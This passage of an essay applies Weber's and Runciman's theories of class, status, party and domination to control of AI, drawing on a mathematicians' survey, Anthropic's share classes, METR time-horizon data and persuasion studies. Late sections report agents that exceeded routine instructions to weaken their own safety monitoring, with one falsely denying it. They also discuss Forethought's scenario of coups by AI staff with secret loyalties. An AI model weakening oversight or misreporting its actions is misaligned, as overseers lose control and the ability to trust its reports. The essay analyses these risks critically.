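More fundamentally, the survey cannot establish whether mathematicians have lost standing, because honour in Weber's sense is what other people grant. That would require asking funders, students, other scientists and the public. The survey shows what the junior members of a status group expect to happen to them. For that purpose the free answers, a random half of which Brandenberger and colleagues publish, are more useful than the percentages.

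Some of these answers describe what Weber predicted. One respondent fears that if hiring criteria stay the same, the job market will become a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Unequal access to computing was one of the few concerns that respondents shared whatever their general opinion of AI. Of the 181 who answered a question about how they pay for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly themselves and 12% had free access from an AI laboratory, though they could tick more than one answer. The laboratory, rather than the market, determines who gets free access. It could choose people by reputation, in which case access to a scarce model would depend on honour rather than money.

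Other answers concern honour itself. One mathematician has written up proofs that AI discovered, and says the papers are good for a CV but nothing to be proud of. Another felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker" when professors asked them to check AI-generated proofs. A third barely uses AI but worries that people will assume otherwise, because a newcomer has no reputation from before AI. Another respondent points out that senior researchers proved their expertise before AI could imitate it. AI may therefore do little harm to the honour of established researchers while making it much harder for new ones to earn any.

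The profession is also changing what it honours. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring when they hire. This makes good practical sense, because a paper no longer proves that its author can do mathematics. But it would also shift honour from papers, which a company's model can produce, to a way of life that only a person can lead. Weber expected threatened status groups to defend themselves in similar ways.

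The mathematician Tarik Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further, arguing that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If other mathematicians accept this, no company can join them, however many theorems its models prove. Weber would probably call this exclusion closure, but that describes the argument's effect and doesn't refute it. Aougab's main concern is that people should have ample opportunity to study and think about mathematics, and people with no job to protect can share that concern.

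It isn't yet clear whether mathematicians will regard using AI or abstaining from it as honourable. Etingof and Gerovitch devote part of their paper to "AI-vegan" mathematicians and ask for respect for those who choose not to use AI. In the survey, one respondent looks forward to no longer having to use AI "shamefully" and alone, while another complains of hostility towards mathematicians who don't embrace it. Weber expected members of a status group to share a settled style of life that they could recognise in each other, but young mathematicians currently seem to be told to follow two different ones.

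None of this gives much honour to the companies that control the models. Weber noted that privileged groups never fully accept a newcomer whose claim rests on wealth, and that they react more sharply the more threatened they feel. One respondent suggests refusing proofs from AI companies until the companies write them up properly and cite the relevant techniques, which in effect requires them to adopt the group's customs. Another takes the companies' side, and writes that a declaration against AI in mathematics made many people in AI lose respect for the Fields Medal. Each side seems to think its own honour is higher. A famous proof may well win a company admiration among engineers and investors, but among mathematicians, control of AI has so far unsettled other people's status more than it has conferred any.

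### Party and the control of Anthropic

For Weber, a party is any group that makes a planned effort to influence what a community does. It may aim to carry out a programme or to win posts and honour for its leader and followers, and it usually aims to do both. It can exist in a social club as well as in a state. Its means range from violence and money to canvassing, speeches and "clumsy hoax". A party can exist only in a community that has a rational order and a staff ready to enforce it, because parties aim to influence that staff and, if possible, fill it with their supporters.

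A company has such an order. It has rules about who elects the directors, and managers who carry out what the directors decide. Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026, is a useful test because it separates the power to decide from the ownership of the business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock. These four show how the separation works:

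| Class | Who holds it | Share in the profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

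The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. By contrast, Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which entitle them to part of the company's economic value but give them almost no say in running it. They have another kind of leverage, however, because they rent chips to the company.

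The co-founders' holding company is a party in Weber's sense, and its power depends on the co-founders staying organised under the rules of the Class F share. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. If fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, the share disappears. No founder can withdraw the share and use it alone, as a rich shareholder could with ordinary stock.

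The trust is harder to classify. It has a lasting purpose, no economic stake and the right to choose most of the directors, so it could be a party with a cause. But the company's own rules set it up as an office, and in that respect it belongs to the order that parties try to influence. Its current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Their reputations probably help make the arrangement credible, which would be a small case of honour supporting power. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders, together with employees, overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left.

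The founders' control of AI seems to result from this power rather than create it. They control the AI because they control the company, and they control the company through an arrangement that has nothing to do with AI. The headline of Lichtenberg's article compares this arrangement with those of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the *New York Times*. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. AI may have made investors more willing to accept such terms, since they badly want shares in the leading developers, but that is bargaining power in a market and so belongs under class.

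AI can still be useful to a party. AI agents could write speeches, canvass voters or look for an opponent's weak points, all of which are on Weber's list of means or close to it. This work would help a party get its people into office, but would make little difference if there were no office to capture.

Many mathematicians who answered the survey want a collective policy on AI. One would strictly follow field-wide norms if there were any, and another complains that individuals keep giving opinions in public while the people who could speak for departments, journals and funding agencies stay silent. These bodies are separate orders, each with its own staff, and none of them governs mathematics as a whole. Young mathematicians could therefore form a party inside a department or a journal, but if they signed a declaration across the discipline, they would have no officials to carry it out.

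### Is party really a third kind of power?

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether Weber meant class, status and party as a set. In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), written long before his scheme of production, persuasion and coercion, Runciman treated class, status and power as the three dimensions of social inequality. Replacing party with power is appealing because people can have more or less power, as they can wealth and honour, whereas a party is an organisation they join or leave. An official who could order a developer to change its model would rank high in power without being rich, admired or a member of any party.

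The sociologist John Scott, in *Weber on Stratification*, rejects both power and party as the third dimension alongside class and status. Power can't be the third because Weber explicitly calls class, status and party aspects of how power is distributed, which makes power the broader category. Scott rules out party by arguing that Weber deals with only two dimensions in this text, class and status, and that these underpin the parties that compete for power. Weber left the text unfinished, and its familiar title came from his editors. Scott finds the missing dimension, politically organised power, in Weber's writings on states, authority and bureaucracy. This kind of power sorts people into ranks of command that Scott calls "echelons".

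Scott's point about power is convincing, but his treatment of party is a little too neat. Weber says that parties are usually part class party and part status party, "but sometimes they are neither". Anthropic's founders might be an example. Their shares give them a common economic interest, but if they keep their pledges they will lose most of that interest and still have the vote. Something other than class or status would then have to explain why they act together, plausibly friendship or a shared view of what AI needs. Weber's "cause" covers the shared view.

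Scott's addition of command is the more important part of his argument for AI. Suppose that Anthropic's directors decide that its models should refuse a certain kind of request. The founders' votes explain how the directors got their seats, and the market explains why customers put up with the decision. Neither explains why employees carry out the decision by retraining the model, or why the model then behaves differently for everyone who uses it. The directors' power to bring this about is command, which Scott is right to say Weber analysed elsewhere. Scott's own examples of command are political associations such as the nation state, so applying his echelons to a company extends the idea.

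### What class, status and party leave out

Most of what people do with control of AI fits Weber's three terms. Renting out chips, selling access to a model and hiring agents are forms of class power. The dispute over who counts as a mathematician is about status, and the founders' control of Anthropic is party power. But several uses of AI fit none of the three terms, and these are the cases that matter for the category test.

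Command is the largest part of control over AI that class, status and party leave out. A developer's right to set a model's behaviour is partly a matter of class, since customers accept it as a condition of sale, but the power to have an instruction carried out belongs to Weber's theory of domination. The three categories also leave out possession outside the market, as when a company keeps its best model to itself and sells nothing made with it. They leave out influence on belief too, except where a party uses it. If millions of people slowly come to share a model's assumptions, their class situation need not change, nobody need gain honour, and it may happen without anyone planning it.

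On a strict reading, control of AI does not fully fit class, status and party. This is weak evidence that AI is a new kind of power, because much older forms of power don't fit either. A general's command over soldiers is none of the three, a newspaper can shape its readers' beliefs without belonging to any party, and Weber left the cattle owner's hold over the serfs outside class. He never offered the three terms as a complete list of the bases of power.

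## What happens to Weber's account of rule when AI does the officials' work?

Weber discusses command mainly in his writings on domination, rather than in his account of class, status and party. He asks why people carry out orders, and much of his answer concerns the officials who turn a ruler's decision into action. AI agents can now do some of these officials' work.

### Authority and a constellation of interests

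In *Economy and Society*, Weber contrasts two forms of domination. In domination by authority, one side has a right to command and the other a duty to obey, as with a prince and his subjects. In domination by a constellation of interests, the stronger side has something that others need, usually because of a monopoly, and they comply because that is their best option in the circumstances. His example is a bank that dominates the credit market. Borrowers accept its terms and put up security because they need the money, but the bank doesn't claim that they have a duty to obey it.

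In a later text, Weber narrows the concept to authority. There, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has economic power, but that alone does not give it authority. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders, expect them to obey regardless of the orders' content, and supervise how they carried them out.

An AI developer's hold over its customers is like the bank's. A company that builds its product on the developer's model accepts the price and the rules of use because it needs the model. The rules look like commands, and the developer may check that customers follow them. But the rules cover only the use of the model, so the developer can't tell a customer whom to hire or where to open an office.

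The bank comparison fails in one respect, because a bank gets its way only if borrowers do something, such as pay on time or pledge a building. A developer can change its customers' products without any action on their part, by retraining a model to refuse certain requests. Still, the developer has this power only over companies that find it worthwhile to stay, so a constellation of interests remains the better description.

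Weber thought that domination through the market could shade into authority, and that many steps lie between ordinary debt and debt slavery. A company that runs its daily business on one supplier's AI agents has moved some way along that scale. Weber also noted that people may find market domination more oppressive than authority, because no rules set out what the stronger side may demand. In the administration he describes, people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one, but a customer whose supplier cuts off access may have no recourse beyond its contract.

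### Why rulers need a staff, and why staff obey

Anyone who wants to command a large number of people normally needs an administrative staff, a group that will reliably carry out general policy and specific orders. Weber lists several motives that can tie the staff to the ruler: habit, personal affection, material advantage and ideals. An arrangement in which the staff serve only for pay is unstable, and he doubts that even all these motives together are reliable enough. Normally the staff must also believe the ruler's authority is legitimate.

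Weber sorts authority by the kind of legitimacy rulers claim. Legal authority rests on rules, and officials obey a superior only within the limits of the office. Traditional authority rests on custom, and retainers obey out of personal loyalty to the chief whom custom has put in charge. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to someone who seems to have exceptional gifts.

A ruler can stop claiming legitimacy to his subjects altogether when they are helpless and his staff clearly share his interests, as the Praetorian guards of Roman emperors might. Such a ruler still needs the staff's belief in his legitimacy more than the subjects' because, Weber adds, the basis on which the staff accept him still greatly affects how the system works.

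Expert officials also gain power over the people they serve. They have technical training, and by doing the job they learn facts that nobody else knows. They protect this advantage with official secrecy, which Weber attributes to a striving for power. He expects a trained permanent official to prevail over a cabinet minister in the long run, because the minister is not a specialist. He thinks only the capitalist entrepreneur has kept some immunity from control by expert officials in modern society.

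Officials, however, do not own the means of administration. The organisation provides the buildings, equipment and money. Officials must account for how they use them, and they leave the files behind if they resign. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber contrasts officials with the medieval vassal, who paid for the administration of his own fief and equipped himself for war. A vassal who quarrelled with his lord therefore still had a castle and soldiers.

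### Two forms of objectified mind

In a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, Weber compared bureaucracy with a machine. He described a machine as objectified mind, meaning somebody's thinking in a fixed form, which can then set the pace of other people's working day. He called bureaucracy objectified mind too, but a living kind, made up of trained specialists, divided responsibilities, rules and ranks. He feared that machines and bureaucracy were together creating a shell of bondage in which people might one day be as powerless as the peasants of ancient Egypt.

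Like a machine, an AI agent is lifeless and owned by somebody, but it can do what Weber's officials do, which is apply general rules to particular cases and record the decisions in writing. Weber assumed that staff and equipment were different things. With agents, the organisation owns or rents the staff along with the equipment. Because the "official" is now one of the means of administration, the separation of officials from those means goes about as far as it can.

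Weber's nearest category to a staff of AI officials is "patrimonial bureaucracy", his term for a hierarchy of offices whose holders are unfree, such as slaves or dependents. Unfree staff have not always stayed loyal to their rulers. The sultans of Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because these soldiers had no local ties to compete with their loyalty to their master. In 1250 the Mamluks took over the country.

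A government that rents its AI agents depends on the supplier, which controls the weights and can change how the agents behave. It is like a prince who gets soldiers quickly by hiring a mercenary captain's army, but then depends on the captain. Weber mentions officers who recruited and led such armies as a business.

### Could a ruler do without human cooperation?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could free a ruler from depending on human staff. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to help or at least stand aside, and each of them might refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to that leader. One person or a very small group could then carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

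Forethought also warns that the people who build an AI system could give it secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires. Its argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

In Weber's terms, Forethought is describing a return from officials to retainers. An official who obeys the law has grounds for refusing a president's unlawful order, but an AI system loyal only to the president has none. This is also why better control of AI doesn't remove the danger. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that a perfectly aligned AI, one that does exactly what the person in charge wants, would be catastrophic if that person were staging a coup.

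One objection is that a ruler needs the old staff to install the new one. Officials would have to buy the systems, connect them to the files and hand over their own duties, and some would foresee the outcome. This seems right if the ruler announces the plan. But a government might replace its staff one office at a time to save money, with no one intending a coup, and a later leader could inherit the AI staff. Outsiders might not notice either. Forethought notes that much of this work is secret, that legislatures often lack access to it, and that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data.

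Another objection is that the ruler would exchange one dependence for another. Agents need chips, electricity and repairs, and they can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some top AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. A ruler who rented agents would also depend on a supplier, who could cut them off or train them to refuse unlawful orders. The objection is strong if the ruler rents agents, but much weaker if the ruler holds the model weights and the hardware, or runs the AI company.

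A ruler's exclusive access to advanced AI may not last, since open-weight models now trail the best public ones by only about three months. Wider access would help the ruler's opponents if they had enough hardware to run the models, but a coup can be over in days, before open-weight models catch up.

A ruler who had dismissed the human staff would have nobody left to check what the agents were doing. The plan therefore works only if the agents are as loyal as they seem. If they are not, the ruler has made it easier for them to take power, much as the sultans did for the Mamluks.

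None of these objections shows that rulers will always need as many people as they do now. A ruler could also benefit without replacing every official. If AI agents could do most of the work adequately for a few months, officials who threatened to resign would have much less bargaining power.

### How much of an administration could AI run?

Some of the best-known figures on what agents can do come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates it by paying professionals to attempt most of the tasks, running each model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A 27-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the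 tasks are, not how long the model works alone.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour.

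The speed of improvement is more certain than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

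Even an exact horizon would be weak evidence about administration. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored automatically, and METR warns that most jobs are not like this. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times come from people new to the project. An official who has handled the same region's water permits for ten years has the knowledge of facts that Weber thought made officials powerful, which a software test doesn't measure.

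OpenAI's figures from its own research staff suggest that AI agents do much worse on real work than benchmark scores imply. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to estimate how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability. For the same models, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work. Naam's extrapolation for the best model on September 1 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

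This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons rather than taking them from METR's measurements, and critics have suggested that some of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible for anyone. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and its models may do better. But even the 46% suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real research, well short of 27 hours.

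A government office needs AI agents to be reliable more than it needs them to handle long tasks. A benefits office decides many short claims under the same rules, and METR measures such work by the length of each piece, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If agents decided 80% of a thousand claims correctly, 200 people would get the wrong decision. The errors might also fall on the same kind of claimant every time. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about that length always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always failed on a certain kind of claim, running the claim again wouldn't help.

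Performance on software tasks could also understate what AI can do in an office. Weber's ideal administration applies abstract rules to written cases, which suits a language model better than many jobs do, and some of its results are easy to check. Work at the higher levels of government is harder. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on such design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. AI may therefore become able to do work that depends on judgment.

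For now, AI companies divide the work much as Weber would expect. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. They hold the position of Weber's minister, but most of them are specialists, an advantage they will lose if the agents' work grows beyond what they can check.

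### Does AI obey as a staff should?

Weber defines obedience by conduct. A person obeys when the content of a command becomes the basis of their action for its own sake, whether they agree with it or submit reluctantly. On this definition, AI agents could obey without believing in anything, although Weber was writing about people and assumed that they had some interest in obeying.

A developer could write a code of conduct that gives its models duties much like those of Weber's official. The code might put human control above finishing a task, and require a model to stop when ordered and to give up on a task rather than break the rules. It would show how the developer wanted its models to behave, but not how they actually behaved.

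An official in a ministry obeys the ministry's legal order. If the ministry staffed itself with AI agents rented from a company with a code like this, the agents would follow the company's rules first and the ministry's instructions only where those rules allow. This might protect the public from a minister planning a coup, but it would give a private company a say in how the state carries out its laws.

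Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 provide some evidence about how AI agents behave. In both, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The company did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

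These agents extended an order beyond its proper limits rather than refusing it. In Weber's account that is also a failure, because an official's authority covers only a defined area. An official who took an instruction to tidy the files as permission to dismiss the auditors would not be a good subordinate, however hard-working. The false denial is arguably worse, because a superior who can't inspect everything depends on truthful reports, and Weber's officials have to account for how they use the organisation's property.

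We can't tell from two incidents how often agents behave like this, or whether these agents wanted power, which was Weber's explanation for official secrecy. Human officials also exceed their powers and lie about it. But a ruler may have reason to worry whatever the agents' motive. A minister can dismiss an official who deceives them and keep the others, whereas copies of one model are likely to share its faults, so replacing one copy with another may not solve the problem.

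Forethought's scenario depends on agents more obedient than these. The same incidents would also worry a lawful government, which needs to know what its staff are doing.

### More distinct than class, status and party make it look

Most of the kinds of power that class, status and party left out, such as a general's command or a newspaper's influence, were old, but a ruler with no human staff would be new. Slave armies, mercenaries and telegraphs changed which people a ruler needed, but none of them let a ruler do without people.

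Such a ruler would also be hard to fit into Weber's classification of authority. He sorted authority by its claim to legitimacy because he thought that the claim determined the type of obedience and the kind of staff. Agents that carried out orders because of their training would not have to accept any claim to legitimacy, so their relation to the ruler would not be legal, traditional or charismatic. By contrast, even the tyrant with the Praetorians needed some standing with the guards. On the category test, this gap is more serious than anything that class, status and party leave out.

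As of late 2026, no government has replaced its officials with AI. Where AI companies supply agents to customers, Weber's constellation of interests describes the relationship well. People who direct agents inside an organisation still hold offices and can still refuse to go along. A ruler with an AI staff might also still need the population to comply, which matters more in Giddens's scheme. So far, AI is only potentially a distinct case in this part of Weber's account. The best evidence that it had become an actual one would be a government that kept collecting taxes, issuing permits and paying pensions after its officials walked out.

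## Which of Runciman's economic, ideological and coercive means does AI supply?

A ruler with an all-AI staff is hard to place in Weber's classification because Weber sorted authority by its claim to legitimacy. Runciman's scheme avoids this difficulty by classifying the means that people in a position can use on others. If the ruler's AI agents ran the army and the police, the ruler would control means of coercion, whether or not anyone believed the ruler had a right to them. But Runciman has only three headings, and control of AI lets people do many things.

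### Power attached to roles

The sociologist W.G. Runciman also chaired his family's shipping business from 1976 to 1990, and the first two volumes of his *Treatise* came out in those years, according to *Garry Runciman*, a memoir for the British Academy (Crouch, 2026). His theory concerns people in roles, such as landlord and tenant, or priest and lay person. In his 1986 lecture, *W.G. Runciman on the tendency of human societies to form varieties*, he describes institutions as related sets of rule-governed practices. Letting a house and paying rent are practices, and two people become landlord and tenant by following them.

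In *From Nature to Culture, from Culture to Society* (2001), Runciman adds that inducements and sanctions back up these rules, although they don't always control what a particular person does. A role can outlast the people who hold it, and can exist while nobody holds it. He pictures each role as a vector in a space whose three dimensions are economic, ideological and coercive power. A medieval bishop with estates, a congregation and a troop of knights would rank high on all three, while a hermit famous for holiness would rank high only on the ideological dimension.

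In Runciman's scheme, a role's position can be written as (*e*, *i*, *c*), for its economic, ideological and coercive power. This notation makes the category test fairly exact. AI would need its own heading if two roles could have the same *e*, *i* and *c* but differ in power because the holder of one controlled AI. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the test shows that AI can greatly increase someone's power without adding a dimension.

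### Why only three?

Runciman treats economic, ideological and coercive means as a complete list, since he distinguishes kinds of society only by how they distribute these three. Anderson's review in the London Review of Books calls the threefold division an axiom that Runciman took from Weber. The three kinds of power always depend on one another, but none can be reduced to another.

An axiom is a starting point, so it needs some other support. Anderson reports that Runciman assumes people everywhere strive equally for wealth, prestige and force. We can also reconstruct a reason for the list from the idea that inducements and sanctions hold roles in place. To make people comply, someone can change what they own, how others regard them, or what happens to their bodies. This reconstruction goes a little beyond what Runciman wrote, but it explains why the list would stop at three.

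The support isn't conclusive, because people also want knowledge, company and love, and someone who can withhold these has power over them. Anderson doubts that prestige belongs on the list. He points out that reputation usually has nothing to do with power, and asks what ideological influence Spinoza or Vermeer had over their contemporaries.

Anderson's larger objection is that societies consist of more than power. Producing goods, raising children and making sense of the world all involve dealings with nature that relations between people can't fully explain. If he is right, Runciman's three kinds could cover all of power and still leave out much of social life. When a model discovers a drug, for example, the company's right to decide who may buy it is a form of power, but the drug's effect on how long people live isn't power over anyone.

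Runciman lists several forms under each heading, and Anderson sets them out in full. The table's last column is an inference about what AI might add.

| Kind of power | Runciman's forms | Possible AI form |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Serfdom, tenancy, small-holding, debt, corvée (unpaid labour owed to a lord or state), caste, wage-labour, slavery | Work by agents that a company owns or rents |
| Ideological | Purity and pollution, hereditary status, sacred rank, ethnicity, age-set, genealogy, occupation, charisma | Deference to a model's answers |
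| Coercive | Conscript army, warrior aristocracy, civilian militia, magnates' levies, servile troops, volunteer professionals, foreign mercenaries | Armed machines under the control of agents |

Taking one form from each row gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 possible kinds of society. If AI added one form to each row, there would be 9 × 9 × 8 = 648, which is 200 more, but still only three kinds of power. The grid is a poor guide to how many of these societies would exist, since Anderson counts only ten kinds of state society in Runciman's final classification and complains that Runciman never explains why so few of the combinations occur.

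### Production

AI is already a means of production. Companies pay for agents to write software that they would otherwise have paid people to write. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Results from OpenAI's and Epoch AI's own work showed that the agents still need a good deal of supervision. For now, most of the economic power goes to people and companies that combine agents with employees.

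A company that kept its best model for its own needs and sold nothing would still have economic power in Runciman's sense, because it would control a means of production that others lacked. Weber's idea of class leaves this case out because it depends on a market, whereas Runciman's economic category includes serfdom and corvée.

None of the eight economic forms describes an agent's work, however. Slavery comes closest, but master and slave are two people who act towards each other under rules, and the master can punish the slave or promise freedom. Developers use "rewards" in training, but these are numbers used to adjust the model's weights, and nobody offers them to a working agent in return for obedience. When a company replaces a clerk with an agent, the role of clerk therefore disappears rather than passing to the agent, and a relationship between the company and its AI supplier replaces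 it. The supplier can exercise economic power over the company by raising its prices, as the clerk could by asking for a raise or going on strike.

### Persuasion

Two large experiments from 2025 show that conversation with a language model can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the conversations moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed.

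Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

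The American figures are probably a better guide to a hard-fought election than the British ones, because most voters already knew a lot about Trump and had heard the arguments. All these people had also agreed to take part in a study. A real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its model, and they could close the window at any time. On the other hand, the models tested are now more than a year old.

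Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models worked mainly by giving people many facts and claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Most of the power to persuade therefore belongs to whoever sets the model's behaviour, and little to a cloud company that only owns the chips.

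Runciman may not count this as ideological power. His *The Darwinian legacy* distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. People's behaviour is "evoked" when they respond by instinct, "acquired" when they have learned it or copied it from others, and "imposed" when they perform a role that formal inducements and sanctions support. War involves all three: young men's readiness to fight, a culture's admiration for warriors, and the army's punishment of deserters. A voter who changes their mind after talking to a model has acquired the new opinion rather than had it imposed, because no role required the change and nobody would have punished them for keeping the old opinion.

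The forms of ideological power Runciman lists don't fit the experiments well either. They are mostly kinds of rank, and according to Anderson the basic ideological practice in the scheme is deference. Someone who changes their mind because a model gave them ten statistics needn't defer to it, and may not know which company trained it. AI can therefore be very persuasive while giving its developer little ideological power in Runciman's sense.

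Some uses of AI come closer to supplying ideological means. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that people who design AI systems exercise power because the systems shape what others believe and want. If AI assistants became the usual way to reach all digital technology, they would select and summarise most of what people learn. The developer of such an assistant would control a channel that users couldn't easily avoid. If schools then required pupils to learn from the developer's model and marked them down for rejecting the views it presented, an institution would be imposing those views. Runciman notes that a preacher's ideas can similarly spread first by imitation and later through roles such as priest and schoolteacher.

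The remaining case is the developer who influences millions of voluntary conversations. Runciman might call this influence rather than power, but he distinguished influence between individuals from the power of institutions, and here an institution has the personal kind of influence on a huge scale. Runciman (1999), in *Social Evolutionism*, admitted that he had not explored in any detail how the two are related. The same gap exists for a national newspaper or a television channel, so it is a problem with the heading and not much of a reason to add a new one for AI.

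### Coercion

Runciman's category of coercive power is broader than Mann's military power because it covers both armed force and the government's ability to enforce the law. Police can use AI to identify people, and armies can use it to design weapons, choose targets or find ways into an enemy's computers.

An attacker who locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom is using a coercive means for an economic aim, because the hospital pays out of fear of what will happen otherwise. Stealing data without the owner noticing is not coercive, because it doesn't make the owner do anything. The same hacking skills would let a government threaten another country's power supply, and defenders need them to find flaws before attackers do.

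Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has deliberately supplied less of this means than it could have. The company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse before releasing it in October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

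The change roughly doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This one test suggests, but can't establish, that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general ability with software. If so, a developer can't supply a model that is excellent at programming unless it is also fairly good at hacking. Moonshot published the weights in November, and users can retrain them, so it no longer has the power to decide how much hacking ability its customers get.

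An army of machines would be hard to place in Runciman's list of coercive forms, as AI agents are in his economic list. His seven coercive forms differ mainly in who fights and why they obey. Conscripts serve because the law compels them, and mercenaries because they are paid. Machines don't need a reason of this kind, but people facing them would still comply out of fear of force, as they do with soldiers.

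### Are instructions a fourth kind of power?

Another way to look for something missing from Runciman's list is to start from what AI does when it helps people exercise power. In their unpublished paper *The Machinery of Power*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) call AI a "general-purpose power technology", or GPPT. They use the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To do this, A usually has to collect data about B, work out how to respond, and then act.

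A speed camera does all of them. It measures a car's speed with radio waves, compares the result with the limit, reads the number plate and looks up the driver, who then gets a fine in the post. Ordinary computers can manage this because a speed limit is a number. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI can also judge behaviour that is hard to put into numbers, such as whether someone in a crowd is rioting or just trying to get to the shops. They describe four ways of getting B to act:

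- restrictions, which make an action very difficult or impossible;
- incentives, which reward or punish it;
- instructions, which tell B what to do;
- persuasion, which leads B to do it voluntarily.

They don't claim the list is complete, and they briefly add recommendations, nudges and the choice of what to reveal. Instructions seem the obvious candidate for a fourth kind of power, since Runciman has no category for command.

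However, Shevlane and Dafoe assume that B will comply with the instructions, and say that incentives or authority could ensure this compliance. A warehouse worker follows an app's instructions for the wage (economic power), a soldier follows an officer's partly for fear of punishment (coercive power), and a monk follows an abbot's out of reverence (ideological power). In each case, the reason to comply comes from one or more of Runciman's three kinds of power rather than from the instruction itself.

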